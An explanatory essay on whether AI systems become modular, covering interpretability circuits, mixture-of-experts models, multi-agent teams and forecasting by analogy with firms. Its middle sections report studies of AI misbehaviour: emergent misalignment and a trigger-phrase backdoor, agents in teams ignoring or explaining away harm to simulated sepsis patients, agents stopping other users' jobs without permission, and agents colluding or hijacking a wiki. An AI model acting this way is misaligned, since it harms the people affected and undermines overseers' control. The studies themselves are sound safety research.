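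When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, components for Texas became active first and then led to Austin. Replacing the Texas components with ones for California changed the answer to Sacramento. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the size of the answer and another to find its last digit. Some of these addition components were also active in other settings, such as when the model had to predict a date in a citation. So large language models reuse some of their parts, unlike the small networks that Csordás and colleagues had studied. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even those explanations described the substitute better than the original network.

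In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero. In the most extreme models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then removed everything a model did not need for a particular task. The parts that remained, called a circuit, were about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

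One circuit closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron is active for any opening quotation mark, and another has positive activity for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, a component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it to determine the closing mark. The full circuit has 12 nodes and nine links. Its main components have 41 links to the rest of the network, so even this simple circuit is not isolated.

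Gao and colleagues also predicted a failure from a circuit. Their model estimated how deeply lists were nested by averaging over the text so far, so a long list should dilute the signal. Long lists did cause errors, both in their model and in ordinary models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that people can explain many individual weights in weight-sparse models, though not in ordinary ones.

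Sparse models are easier to understand, but Gao and colleagues called them extremely inefficient to train and run, and thought they were unlikely ever to match the best models. This supports Ngo's view that insisting on understandable parts would be uncompetitive. However, the inefficiency may come from this method, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models offered a better trade-off between ability and clarity.

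### Mixture of experts

Developers also build divisions into many large models to save computation. A language model usually processes each token in a series of layers. In each layer, one stage brings in information from other tokens and a second stage processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the second stage with several alternatives, called experts. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token and runs only the highest-scoring ones.

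The layer then adds up the chosen experts' outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. If two experts score 2 and 1, a common formula gives them weights of

e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73 and e¹ / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.27.

Mixtral, which Mistral released in 2023, has eight experts in each layer and uses two of them per token. It has 47 billion weights but uses only 13 billion for any one token, so it needs much less computation than a model of the same size that uses all its weights.

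Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or chemistry, despite their name. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, and usually includes a penalty for sending too many tokens to the same experts. That penalty keeps all the experts in use, but it can also make them less specialised. Mixtral routes each token again in each of its 32 layers, so no single expert handles a token from start to finish.

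Mistral's *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reported no obvious pattern by subject in the router's choice of experts. Texts on biology and philosophy went to much the same experts. The router responded more to form, for example by sending the indentation in computer code to the same experts. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2024) reported clearer specialisation in *OLMoE*, a model with 64 smaller experts per layer, some of which mostly handled scientific papers or code. Despite their name, the experts in these models therefore only sometimes specialise in ways that people recognise.

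Even within the chosen experts, most neurons matter little for a particular token. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire tested this on a mixture-of-experts model from the Qwen family. When they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. A month earlier, their colleague Cammarata had argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can understand most neurons directly, and that networks had only looked hopelessly tangled to researchers because of poor network designs and weak tools.

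In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models with the same limit on added error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Anyone trying to understand what a larger model is doing therefore has more active neurons to follow. Even a neuron with one clear job may depend on thousands of others, so having one job does not make it a module.

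### When narrow training has broad effects

Retraining a model can also reveal how its abilities are connected. If changing one behaviour alters many others, the behaviours probably share something inside the network.

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics or politics. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, some of the model's answers praised the enslavement of humans by AI or gave dangerous advice. About a fifth of its answers to eight questions the researchers had selected were of this kind, compared with none of the original model's. The same code did not have this broad effect when users in the examples had asked for flawed code for a security class.

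Training on programming changed the model's answers about everything else, which suggests entanglement, but a single shared part could produce the same result. In modular software, a fault in a component that every other component uses can also appear everywhere at once. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for such a shared part in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of internal activity that normally accompanies text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in an ordinary model produced bad behaviour, and weakening it in a retrained model reduced the bad behaviour. Retraining on a few hundred good examples also largely reversed the change.

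By contrast, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If good conduct came from one shared part of the network, improving it in one setting should improve it in others. Lindsey's experience suggests that the new behaviour can instead remain separate and appear only in situations that resemble the training examples.

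The same method can produce either outcome. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples that contained flawed code when the prompt included a trigger phrase and secure code otherwise. The retrained model then behaved badly on a wide range of unrelated questions, but mainly when the phrase was present. These results are weak evidence about how modular a network is overall. They do show that its internal divisions need not follow the ones people would draw, such as between programming and ethics, and that developers cannot yet reliably predict how far a change will spread.

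### Parts without interfaces

Hanson's fourth premise holds up well, because researchers have found much structure that nobody could see in 2019. But the parts they found differ from the modules in Parnas's indexing program in ways that matter for the rest of Hanson's argument.

A trained network has no agreed interface between its language neurons and its reasoning neurons. Any later neuron may depend on any detail of the activity before it, and people discover these dependencies by breaking something. Armstrong and colleagues, for example, found that the loss of code neurons reduced scores in mathematics.

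Replacing a part is harder still. A company that dislikes its payment provider can switch to another, but it cannot buy better arithmetic neurons from a rival developer and insert them into its model. Training adjusts each part to the others, and two networks that start from different random weights generally end up with different internal codes. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008 about two AIs with separate concepts of an apple. Translating between these codes may be possible. Gao and colleagues have trained converters between the internal activity of a sparse model and that of an ordinary one, but their results are preliminary. Until such methods work well, outside suppliers cannot compete to provide parts of a network, so a model full of specialised parts could still be a single company's product.

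Parts inside a network also offer less of the protection Drexler wanted from having services communicate in a form people can read. The closest equivalent in current models is the readable reasoning they write out before answering. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. His team has shifted much of its effort from the long-term goal of fully explaining networks to more immediate safety work, including ways to monitor internal activity directly.

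Some useful boundaries inside trained networks exist because developers chose them before training. A July 2026 entry on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describes a way to confine potentially harmful knowledge to particular modules, which the developer can then switch on or off. Han and colleagues also cite work in which researchers trained a model's experts to specialise along the lines of human brain networks without reducing its reasoning ability.

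## Systems built from many models and agents

Developers also divide AI systems into parts outside the neural network. Nearly every AI product surrounds its model with ordinary software, and many products give one job to several copies of a model or to several different models. These parts exchange messages and files that people can often read, much as Drexler hoped. Researchers have now measured the gains and losses from using such arrangements instead of a single agent, a comparison that mostly concerns unity of assembly.

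### Can the hardest tasks be divided?

In 2019 nobody had much evidence, so Drexler's critics argued from examples. Ngo argued that strong services are hard to make safe and weak ones are hard to combine competitively. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he illustrated the difficulty of combining services with the post he was writing. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that changed as he wrote, and he did not see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the post.

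The first half of the dilemma arises again when something has to combine the weak services. Ngo thought an overseer that could combine them for any task would need to understand the world broadly and follow plans over long periods. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, in which case the two men would disagree about how well a divided overseer could compete. Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process once human judgement no longer improved on the AI's.

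McCluskey considered what this would mean for cancer research. Drexler wanted people to split the project into narrower goals, with a lot of help from AI, and to check each one. He worried that an AI told to cure cancer and then left alone might misjudge what people would accept as a cure, for instance by proposing to freeze patients or copy their minds into computers. McCluskey guessed in *Drexler on AI Risk* that the checking might delay a cure by hours or months. He expected most people to accept that delay, but the example unsettled him because it was close to a real temptation.

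He had reason to be uneasy. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year, so a one-month delay in a complete cure could mean about 800,000 more deaths. Even if a divided system worked just as well, many people would want to skip the checks.

### What surrounds a model

In 2015, long before language models became popular, Sculley and colleagues at Google wrote that the learning code was only a small fraction of a real machine-learning system. They called the infrastructure around it, which collects data, runs the model for users and checks for faults, "vast and complex". McCluskey cited the paper as a reason to expect modularity to stay valuable even if the learned parts were not modular. But the amount of code is a poor guide to where a system's ability comes from, because a short program can run a language model whose weights contain nearly all of its knowledge.

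An agent needs software around the model, called a scaffold, that supplies tools, memory, instructions and checks. The scaffold first gives the model its task and a list of tools, such as a search engine. The model writes a request to use one of them. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, repeating this until the job is finished or the budget runs out. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so the scaffold may also save notes for later. The scaffold can also block some requests, such as those to delete files.

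Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, after GPT-4 appeared. He thought its general picture fitted events well, but he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and a single general technology was now providing many different ones. He had also argued that a general agent would be too complex to build as one system. He wrote that language models had weakened that argument considerably, though not decisively. He now thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and somebody probably would build them. He defended his general picture by arguing that a general model makes specialisation easier, because developers can fit it to a narrow role with instructions or extra training.

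This changes the forecast from many specialised models to many specialised roles, and it makes Ngo's dilemma harder to avoid. Unlike a translation model from 2019, a general model told to translate may be able to plan a cyberattack, so only its training, instructions and scaffold keep it to its role.

In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler wrote that "Compound, multi-component AI systems have become dominant." He cited a February 2024 post from Berkeley AI Research, which AIhub republished. One of the post's examples was AlphaCode 2, a Google system that used language models to write up to a million candidate programs for a problem and then filtered them. The post also reported that, among language-model applications at customers of the software company Databricks, 60% looked up documents for the model to read and 30% used chains of several steps.

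Drexler is right by this standard, but the standard is low. A chatbot that looks up a company's holiday policy counts as a compound system, and so would the unified agent that Shah imagined, since it would presumably use a search engine. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler argued more ambitiously that once AI can coordinate other AI systems, specialisation becomes more worthwhile, and that more specialisation makes better coordination more valuable. If so, teams of agents should increasingly outperform agents working alone.

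### A coordinator and its workers

A team of agents usually has a coordinator that divides up the job and workers that each do a part. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from 2025, describes a typical example. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan, because it could lose the plan once its text exceeds 200,000 tokens. It then starts several workers, usually three to five, and gives each an aim, a format for its answer and limits on what to cover. The workers search at the same time and send back condensed findings. The lead agent decides whether it needs more research, and a final agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

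A team of agents, with Claude Opus 4 leading and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as workers, scored 90.2% higher on Anthropic's internal research test than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, a list of large American firms. Opus 4 alone searched for them one after another and failed.

But a team also typically uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic found that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many. On a separate test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the differences in performance, so much of the team's advantage may have come from using more tokens. Dividing the work helped make that possible, because each worker has its own context window and the team can read more than one agent can hold.

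Delegation went wrong in familiar ways. When the lead agent gave a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one worker studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others did the same work on current supply chains. Early versions sometimes started 50 workers to answer a simple question.

Anthropic thought that most programming was a poor fit for teams of agents because its parts depend too much on one another. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan (2025), a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, based a general warning on this problem. He argued that every action carries unstated decisions, and that separate agents will make decisions that conflict. For example, if two agents build a simple game about a flying bird, one may draw cartoon scenery while the other makes the bird photorealistic, even though both followed their instructions. In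 an interview, *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), the host compared splitting a task among agents to a game of telephone, in which a message changes as people pass it on. Williamson had used much the same comparison to explain why large firms lose control.

Yan and Anthropic disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* pointed out that agents that mainly read are easier to combine than agents that mainly write. If two agents read the same article, the duplication wastes some money, but if they make incompatible changes to a program, they may break it. Ten months after his first post, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition had begun to use teams of agents successfully. Several agents contributed ideas or criticism, but only one wrote at a time. He still saw little real use of large groups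 of agents writing in parallel.

### Which tasks gain from a team

To separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of spending more, researchers have to give teams and single agents the same budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared a single agent with four kinds of small team:

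- independent agents, whose answers a final step simply joins together;
- a coordinator with workers;
- equals who discuss the problem with one another;
- a coordinator whose workers can also talk among themselves.

The table shows the single agent's average success rate on five of the six tests, and the relative change in that rate with the best and worst kinds of team.

| Test | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
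|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

In financial analysis, one agent could read news about a merger while another read official filings and a third studied the company's operations. A coordinator then combined their findings, and success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each step depended on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and the team used up its budget on messages.

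These results support both Ngo's claim that some tasks divide badly and Drexler's claim that others divide well. Across all six tests, using a team had almost no effect on average (−0.3%). The small gain in web research suggests that much of Anthropic's far larger gain came from the extra tokens, although the two results come from different models and questions.

Kim and colleagues found that, by one measure based on the tokens in the agents' records, independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and teams with a coordinator by a factor of 4.4. But independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents, at 63% of tasks on average compared with 53.4%.

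### From flat teams to hierarchies

Some researchers now use the history of firms as a guide to AI. For example, the 2025 paper *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* argues that studies of how firms grow can help developers decide when to add agents. This in effect turns Hanson's third premise into engineering advice.

The coding company Cursor arrived at a similar design by trial and error. Its first large teams of agents had no managers and coordinated through a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two could not change it at once. Twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting. Some agents also failed while holding the lock, and others changed the file without locking it.

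Cursor then let every agent read the file freely and rejected an agent's edit only if the file had changed since that agent read it. This was more reliable, but the agents made small, safe changes and avoided difficult problems, and none took responsibility for a complete feature. Finally, Cursor divided them into planners and workers. Willison's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reports that planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Hundreds of agents wrote more than a million lines of code this way. ZenML's *Scaling Multi-Agent Autonomous Coding Systems* (2026) reports that the agents built a web browser from scratch in about a week.

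The line count does not show how good the browser was, and Cursor was describing its own work without a controlled comparison. It is also possible that hierarchy suits these agents because they learned from text by people who work in hierarchies. Cursor's account is still useful evidence because the company tried the flat arrangement first and gave it up after two versions failed.

Brooks's warning about adding programmers also seems to apply to agents. In tests of application development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that. Total cost kept rising as the team grew.

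Teams of AI agents also have a problem that Brooks never faced, because their members can be identical. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose where to send a job. Option A could complete six jobs and option B two, so a group did best if it sent six or seven requests to A and the rest to B. Each agent also saw a number. When all nine agents saw the same number, they tended to act alike, and in 17 of 24 groups every agent chose A, so the group completed only six jobs. When the agents saw different numbers, 9 of the 24 groups completed all eight jobs. Agents overall chose A almost equally often in both conditions, so the improvement came from variety within each group.

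### Teams in which nobody is responsible

Patel expected a firm of AI copies to avoid many of the problems of human organisations, because the copies would all work for the company. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested similar teams in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model and none with a private aim. The manager split a project into eight parts, one for each programmer, and the programmers could not talk to one another.

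One project was a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 or less, which was impossible. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Treating those 27 and sending everyone else home would have cost $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The $1,000 target left enough money to treat only 14.

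Single agents usually favored safety, while teams favored saving money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the programs that teams built caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than those a single agent built, a difference of 16 or 17 patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

A second project contradicted the apparent pattern that better models make worse teams. The task was to recommend news articles that would attract many readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot predict how safely a team will behave from how its members behave individually, or from how a team behaved on a different project.

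Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the records of each run to find out what had gone wrong. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program. When they noticed that it would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Across all the models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for a single agent's program than for a team's. After the researchers allowed for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points. They called the cause diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a crowd fail to help.

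The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document stating what safety required and for one programmer to become the safety lead, with permission to change any file. Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat.

The evidence for what caused the gap is weaker than the evidence that the gap exists. The reader model had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its judgement, and the same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news project. Developers also usually want agents to stay within an assigned task. But the sepsis result matters for comparisons between firms and AI. Williamson traced many problems of organisation to people who deceive others for their own benefit. These agents had no reason to do so, but dividing the work among them was enough to cause problems.

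### One agent for everyone, or one each

In ordinary life, agents will often work for people who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator acting for every user with a setup where each user had a separate agent and the agents could message one another. The researchers tested both in 77 scenarios, with up to five models.

In the hardest setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running jobs on AI models. In one scenario, they wanted 288 million tokens but had 100 million. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the coordinator achieved 32% and separate agents 12%. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

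Agents based on GPT and Qwen models had the opposite fault, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a developer who looked only at the group's total would reward the interference.

Agents did not always act on each other's messages. In another setting, agents arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The request reached the ordering agent in 94 to 99% of runs, but that agent had taken it in before ordering in only 47 to 67% of them.

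Different remedies worked in different settings. For the shared budget, adding a team leader helped at every team size, and with the right instructions teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. For the meals and trips, letting only a leader place the order made almost no difference. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages worked much better, fixing 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them. At a simulated clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the ordinary coordinator.

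These results resemble Coase's explanation of why firms exist, since central direction often did better than negotiation between separate parties. But Coase compared firms with markets, and these agents had no market. A researcher with an unimportant job could not sell a share of the budget to someone with an urgent one, and the agents could not sign enforceable contracts. The experiments show how badly agents can do without a manager or prices, so they are weak evidence against Shahidi and colleagues' prediction of cheaper markets.

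### Whether better models absorb their scaffolds

People who expect a unified system can accept all this but argue that scaffolds are temporary. Developers add outside structure to make up for something a model cannot do, then train a later model to do it. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collects examples. DeepMind's first champion Go program used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and its successor AlphaGo Zero combined the two. Users once got better answers by telling a language model to reason step by step, and OpenAI then trained its o1 model to reason this way without being told.

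If models absorb their scaffolds, the benefit of a team should shrink as single agents improve. Kim and colleagues found this pattern, and estimated that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of a task's examples. Every kind of team did worse than one agent at fixing software, where single agents averaged 52.2%. The exact threshold is very uncertain because it depends on an estimated effect of team size that they could not distinguish from zero. Anthropic similarly found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

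Other evidence goes against it. Yan's company at first avoided teams of agents but began using some while models were improving quickly, and better models should be better at delegating. A team that no longer helps with last year's tasks may still help with much longer ones. Cursor used teams for projects that would take people months, because single agents struggled with those projects. This fits the pattern Shah described for individual tasks, in which single networks take over older problems while people build structured systems for harder ones.

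Some scaffolding also provides guarantees that no amount of training can. A more careful model would read its messages before ordering dinner, but only the rule in the software ensures that it does. The same is true of passwords, spending limits and records of what an agent did. Banks do not let cashiers audit themselves, and for the same reason a company might let one very capable model do all the thinking but keep these controls outside it.

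### General intelligence as a patchwork

If groups can do things their members cannot, the first general AI might be a group. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind called this the patchwork hypothesis in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), and acknowledged Drexler's influence. They imagined many agents, none generally intelligent, passing each task to whichever agent does it best. One agent might find a company's filings, a second extract the figures and a third analyse the trend, while a fourth directs them and writes the report.

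Like Barnett, Tomašev and colleagues expected customers to keep buying cheaper models for jobs that do not need the most capable one. Scaffolds make agents more specialised, because a scaffold that makes an agent better at law may make it worse at other things. Common standards for messages between agents make them easier to combine. Tomašev and colleagues thought the change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduced a much better coordinator. People might also be part of the patchwork, doing small tasks that the agents assign to them.

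Kim and colleagues' results on financial analysis fit this example almost exactly, but their Minecraft results show that a group can also be less capable than one of its members. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not complete software tasks that would take a person three hours. Single agents now often finish tasks that would take a day or more, which leaves less for a patchwork to add. Tomašev and colleagues also recognised that many of the specialists could be copies of one model with different tools. Such a patchwork would still be made of separate agents, but they might all have the same weights and the same owner.

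A patchwork of agents could become generally intelligent without anyone noticing, because developers usually test one system at a time. Tomašev and colleagues suggested tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and looking for groups that form lasting and unusually close connections. They also wanted agents to trade with one another only inside controlled markets that are cut off from the open internet and real financial systems.

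Groups of agents can do harm well before they become generally intelligent. Paliskara and colleagues cite a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another in which a swarm of agents hijacked a public wiki. They note that agents misbehaved in this way even though they shared the goal of solving a security task, and that agents working for different people may have no common goal.

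Drexler would guard against collusion among agents by giving them opposing roles, with some proposing plans and others competing to find faults in them. He also relies on training the agents differently and limiting how they communicate. A patchwork made of copies of one model would lack the differences in training, and the common messaging standards that Tomašev and colleagues expect could weaken the limits on communication.

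## When a past pattern is a guide to something new

Developers who assign managers and safety leads to teams of AI agents are copying arrangements that have worked in firms. They are relying on Hanson's third premise, that advanced AI resembles firms and software closely enough for the same patterns to carry over. His argument depends on this premise more than on any other, because even a complete history of firms and software would not help forecast AI if AI lacked whatever produced the patterns.

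### Forecasting from similar cases

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to judge how a new case is likely to turn out. People often forecast more accurately this way than by thinking hard about the new case itself. In one experiment, people who described exactly when, where and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, on average. People who only predicted when they would finish expected to be done four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days early but finished one day early. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline, so they already had the information for an accurate forecast.

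Psychologists call a forecast from past cases the outside view, and a forecast from the details of the case at hand the inside view. Yudkowsky described studies of these two kinds of forecast in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010).

A well-known weakness of the method is that a new case belongs to many reference classes at once. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 40-year-old motorcyclist with no past accidents is to make a claim this year. If 3% of 40-year-olds, 8% of motorcyclists and 2% of people with no past accidents make a claim each year, the insurer has three different answers. It can solve the problem by counting claims among customers who match on all three points. Nobody can do this for advanced AI, because there are no past cases to count.

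The choice of trend causes the same difficulty. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast interview with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, one of the speakers noted that people who extend the recent progress of AI models expect full automation around 2027 or 2030. Hanson instead extends the share of the economy that AI has automated so far, which puts full automation centuries away.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still have to learn how this success declines on other types of question. A good record on elections is itself a past pattern, and it may not show how well AI can forecast the structure of future AI.

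### Programs, firms and displaced designs

Large programs are an obvious reference class for AI. Their history suggests that AI will have modules wherever people need to keep changing it one part at a time. The history of large firms suggests that AI will have a few very large owners rather than just one.

A third possible class is the hand-designed AI systems that trained networks replaced in vision, speech, translation and Go. Their replacement suggests that the divisions people draw will disappear from AI once there is enough data and computing power.

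These forecasts are partly about different kinds of unity, so they conflict less than they seem to. All three patterns would hold if three companies each owned a general model whose internal structure nobody designed, and sold it in products with many modules. The forecasts do conflict over how to build the best possible system for a difficult new job ten years from now. The history of programs suggests assembling it from parts, while the history of displaced designs suggests training it as a whole.

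Counting cases doesn't resolve the conflict. There have been millions of programs, but until recently people wrote all of them, so they are weak evidence about programs that no person has to understand. Sutton gave only four examples, and he traced them all to cheaper computing, so they are closer to one independent case than to four.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky wrote his 2010 post because he thought people were using the outside view to end arguments. A participant on the same website had dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion because it resembled earlier beliefs in a coming new world, none of which had come true. Hanson instead grouped AI with the rare occasions when growth had sped up. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. The human population doubled every 230,000 years under hunting and every 860 years under farming, and the industrial economy was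 doubling about every 15 years. He extrapolated that in the next stage the economy would double every week or two.

Yudkowsky suggested his own comparison, grouping self-improving AI with the origin of life and the change from evolution's designs to human ones. In both cases, anyone who expected things to continue much as before would have predicted far too little change. He called the exchange "reference class tennis", because whatever happened, someone could say afterwards that it had resembled their examples.

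He accepted that the outside view works for homework, because a student's next essay is like another ball drawn from the same barrel as the past ones. But he did not think the invention of farming and the arrival of self-improving AI came from the same barrel. For something so new, he preferred to reason about causes and make only weak, vague predictions. He also objected to Hanson's suggestion that people who reject the outside view often do so to show off their inside knowledge, because the suggestion discouraged them from giving their reasons.

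Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent much time on Yudkowsky's arguments and was not trying to stop the discussion. He thought the inside and outside views differed only in degree. Outside views, he said, use concepts close to the surface, whose value is widely known, while inside views use more hidden concepts and longer chains of inference. He wanted people to compare the track records of the concepts they relied on, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky did not object, but thought they should also list the past events without their labels and see how much those events implied about AI.

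Yudkowsky's objection is strong against a forecast based on three or four changes in growth over 550 million years, but weaker against Hanson's 2019 argument, which draws on a huge number of firms and programs. Reasoning about causes can also fail. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected deep insights from a small group to matter most, but the leading models have come from companies that spend enormous sums on computing.

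Hanson later brought the two positions closer together. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that past experience is relevant only in a similar regime, with the same sort of problems, tools, people and incentives. This implies that a pattern carries over only if its cause does. Machine learning has changed the tools, and a firm staffed by AI would change the people, so applying his condition requires a closer look at what causes structure.

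### The two watchmakers

Herbert Simon illustrated one such cause in *The Architecture of Complexity* with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who each make watches with 1,000 parts. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever a watchmaker answers, the piece he is working on falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one sequence, so he loses the entire unfinished watch when he takes a call. Hora first makes stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger unit, and ten of the larger units into a watch, so he loses only the unit he is working on.

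Let *p* be the chance of an interruption at each step. The chance of completing *n* steps in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, Tempus finishes only about 43 watches in a million attempts, since 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.000043. Hora has to complete 111 units per watch (100 small, 10 larger and the watch itself), but each attempt has a 90% chance of success. The average number of steps needed to complete *n* in a row is

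((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p.

Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora needs 10.6 steps per unit, or 1,174 per watch, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long. Simon put the ratio at about 4,000 because his shortcut counted only five steps for each of Hora's attempts, although most take all ten.

The table gives the average number of steps per watch for different values of *p*.

| Chance of interruption at each step | Tempus, without units | Hora, with units |
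|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,000 | 1,174 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 |

When interruptions are rare enough, Tempus is slightly faster, because Hora needs 110 extra steps to join his units. Someone who had studied watchmakers only in busy shops would wrongly conclude that all good watchmakers work like Hora.

Training a neural network is also a long process that can be interrupted. But developers regularly save a copy of all the weights, so if a computer fails, they lose only the work since the last copy. Like Hora, they avoid starting over, but they don't have to divide the network into parts to do it.

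An agent that works through a task of 1,000 steps is more like the watchmakers. If it has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, it will almost never finish correctly without checks. It will do far better if it can test its work every ten steps and go back to the last good version when a test fails. This requires dividing the task at points where a test can reveal mistakes. As agents become more reliable, they will need fewer divisions for tasks of the same length, though people may respond by giving them longer tasks.

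### Which causes apply to AI

People divide firms and programs into parts for other reasons too. Attention is limited, communication takes time, and mistakes are easier to find when only a few components could have caused them. Demands change, and separate owners want to keep control of what is theirs. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each reason applies to three aspects of AI.

| Cause of structure | Training a network | Running agents | A firm staffed by AI |
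|---|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | Hardly: nobody has to follow the weights | Yes: a model can take in only so much text at once | Partly: the firm can buy more attention but has more to watch |
| Costly communication | Partly: moving data between chips takes time | Yes: messages use up the budget and lose detail | Less than in a human firm |
| Locating errors | Little: training adjusts all the weights together | Yes: one bad change can break a whole program | Yes, and copies may overlook the same error |
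| Changing demands | Little, if the developer can train a new model | Yes, when agents maintain a program | Yes |
| Separate owners | Rarely: one developer usually trains the whole network | Often: agents work for different people | Mostly in dealings with other firms |

The causes are weakest for training, so the history of firms and programs is weak evidence that people will design the inside of a network. A network can still develop specialised parts for other reasons, such as the need to keep skills from interfering with one another.

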